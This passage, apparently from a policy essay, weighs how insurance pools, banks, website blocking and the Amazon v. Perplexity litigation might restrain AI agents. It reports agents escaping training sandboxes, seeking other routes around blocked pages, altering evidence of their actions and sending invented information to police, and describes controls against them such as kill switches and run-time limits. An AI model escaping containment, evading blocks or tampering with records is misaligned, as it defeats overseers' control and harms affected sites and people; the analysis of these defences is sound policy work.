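Another proposal is for developers to insure one another and set minimum standards for joining. American nuclear utilities did something similar after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, creating a jointly owned insurer and an organisation to inspect members' plants. They had a strong shared interest because another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all.

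An insurance pool of this kind could influence how developers train models, which ordinary insurance mostly doesn't. Members would pay for each other's containment failures, so each would want to know whether the others had sealed their test environments. They could require an independent attempt to break out of those environments before every large training run, or charge members more for training on the live web.

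Without such standards, the pool would make things worse. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them causes an incident that costs $1 billion. It pays $200 million and the others pay $800 million. Because each developer bears only a fifth of the cost of its own carelessness, it has more reason to connect its systems than it did when uninsured. To prevent this, premiums would have to rise and fall with each member's own risk.

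The standards would also raise the antitrust problem again, because competitors would be agreeing on rules and penalising anyone who broke them. The competitors could argue that an insurer has to control the risks it covers, which is a better defence than a general appeal to safety. But a start-up that couldn't afford to meet the entry requirements would have a reasonable complaint, especially if large customers began to insist on membership.

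### Banks and other cautious customers

Several American banks tightened limits on their AI agents after the July attack, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources in banking and other industries. No bank had suffered such an incident. Some banks set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

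The banks separated agents from critical systems, gave them narrower credentials, and moved passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach so that an agent couldn't alter the evidence of its actions. They are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and find any other processes it has started. They are also rehearsing how to handle loans and fraud checks without agents, because a bank that can't do the work any other way will hesitate to use the switch.

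Some banks now also limit how long an agent may run, which may be the simplest of these controls and one of the most useful. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI's September run went on for hours after the alert. A one-hour limit would have ended either run much sooner, even if nobody had noticed a problem. The limit has to cover any processes the agent starts, or a copy could continue after the original stops. Such a limit also rules out the long unattended jobs that developers promote as the main attraction of their newest agents.

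Banks treat outside agents more strictly than their own, and were already blocking other companies' agents from operating inside customer accounts. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, told investors that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Nadia's agent could pay a deposit with her saved card, but it couldn't log in to a bank with this policy and move money between her accounts.

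All the major banks still use agents for work such as payments and wealth management. Complete bans have tended to come early and then weaken. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because the tool might leak data, and in September 2025 it announced that staff would get access.

Banks can change a developer's choices mainly by reducing what the developer gains from an open connection. If some of the customers Ash hoped to win will buy only a restricted agent, Ash earns less than 8 from connecting without limits, and a smaller risk of incidents is enough to deter it. Banks are large customers with demanding regulators, so a developer that wants their business has to build expiring credentials, complete records and a working shutdown. It can then offer the same controls to everyone else at little extra cost.

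Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that banks ask how developers train their models. But one source said that the Hugging Face attack had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. If that is right, a failure in OpenAI's testing cost AI companies sales, possibly including companies that had nothing to do with it. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep their own tests sealed and to want their rivals to do the same. One anonymous remark is slim evidence, and sales figures from the banks' suppliers would be much better.

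### How a website recognises an agent

A website that wants to block or charge agents has to recognise them first. The usual method is to check the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting program. A program can send any text there, so an agent that uses an ordinary browser's string looks like a person. Sites can also check the network address a request comes from. That works when an agent runs on its developer's servers and the developer publishes their addresses, but an agent in a browser on a user's laptop shares the user's address.

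A stronger method uses cryptographic signatures. The developer signs each of its agent's requests with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can forge the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. Signatures let a site admit agents it trusts, but they don't help it detect agents that leave the signature off, because most human visitors' requests are unsigned too.

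Network companies can apply these checks for many sites at once. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) by default for new customers. It also began testing a way to charge crawlers. The site answers a request with a price instead of a page, the crawler repeats the request, agreeing to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money.

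Per-page fees cost far more for developers who store copies of the web than for agents that browse it live. At a tenth of a cent per page, the ten pages that Nadia's agent reads to fix her dishwasher would cost one cent. A developer that copies a billion pages for an offline training environment would pay $1 million, or $52 million a year if it refreshed them every week. Site owners have good reasons to charge for bulk copying, but the fee falls mostly on stored copies, which are safer for everyone else than live access. Sites that block crawlers completely also leave gaps in those copies.

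Blocking can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. An agent that meets a blocked page may look for another route, as the models did when Anthropic's exercises were impossible. Developers need to train agents to treat a refusal as final and report it to the user, and sites can help by stating plainly that they don't admit agents.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

The main court fight over agents that act on a site against its owner's wishes is between Amazon and Perplexity. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant in its user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon block it.

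Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) rests on the conclusion that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's own servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court also noted that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an assistant.

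In 2016 the same court had ruled the other way, finding a company called Power Ventures liable under the hacking law for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

The August ruling is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as negligence law, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the one gaining access. It confirmed that Amazon can still regulate visitors through its terms of service. In September the court let its decision stand, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

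The court's reasoning protects developers when a customer sends an agent to Amazon, because the customer is then the user. It protects them much less during training and testing, since OpenAI is the only user when it runs 1,200 agents in a test. However, the hacking law requires intentional access, and OpenAI would answer that it never meant its agents to leave the sandbox. Claims based on carelessness, such as California's public nuisance claim, therefore look better suited to containment failures than hacking claims do.

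Amazon has since relied more on contract. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a message saying that unauthorised agents break its conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment details.

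On 1 December a judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims against Perplexity but let the ones about iPhones and iPads go ahead, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

LinkedIn has used contract law successfully against a company that copied its pages. In 2022 a US appeals court found that the company, hiQ, had probably not broken the federal hacking law by copying public profiles. LinkedIn then won a ruling that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled.

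Amazon also has a commercial reason to block agents, because it sells its own AI shopping tools and complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. If large sites admit only agents whose makers pay or make a deal, the limits will follow business interests and may have little to do with safety. An unknown developer could lose access even if its agent is much more careful than those of large developers that keep it.

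Blocking an agent directly reduces its value to its buyer. A shopping agent that can't open Amazon is much less useful, and Meta can't make up for that by improving the model. It can identify the agent, negotiate, or try to disguise it better. Blocking encourages developers to identify their agents only if identified agents get something in return. If a site turns away every agent that identifies itself and misses most of those that don't, developers will learn not to identify theirs.

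### Who can ignore these pressures

| Pressure | Training and testing | Products | Who can mostly ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between developers | Could work if outsiders check compliance | Legally risky | Anyone who doesn't join |
| State lawsuits | Direct, but usually after harm | Direct | Developers with few assets, or none within the courts' reach |
| Ordinary insurance | Little effect | Affects business users most | Sellers to consumers, who rarely insure against an agent's mistakes |
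| Large customers | Indirect, through reputation | Strong for workplace agents | Developers that don't sell to banks or similar firms |
| Website blocks | Only if models use the live web | Strong on large sites | Developers whose agents pass as people |

Lawsuits deter small developers less than the size of the damages might suggest. If a start-up with $10 million in assets causes $1 billion of damage, it loses $10 million and goes bankrupt, so the other $990 million has no effect on its decisions. Customers could fix this by refusing to buy from developers without enough insurance, just as people often refuse to hire uninsured builders. That would work for software sold to companies but not for apps that people download for free.

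A foreign developer with no American offices can ignore an American judgment if it keeps its money elsewhere. It would have more trouble ignoring banks if it wanted them as customers, and Amazon can block a Chinese AI agent as easily as an American one. None of these measures would reveal what the developer connects its models to during training.

Website blocks are also the only one of these pressures that still applies when somebody runs an open-weight model at home. There is no company to sue or insure and no sale to refuse, but the site can still try to block the agent. Large retailers can pay specialists to detect agents. The police department whose tip form received invented information from one of Anthropic's models probably can't, and a small public body has little to offer a developer in exchange for keeping its agents away.
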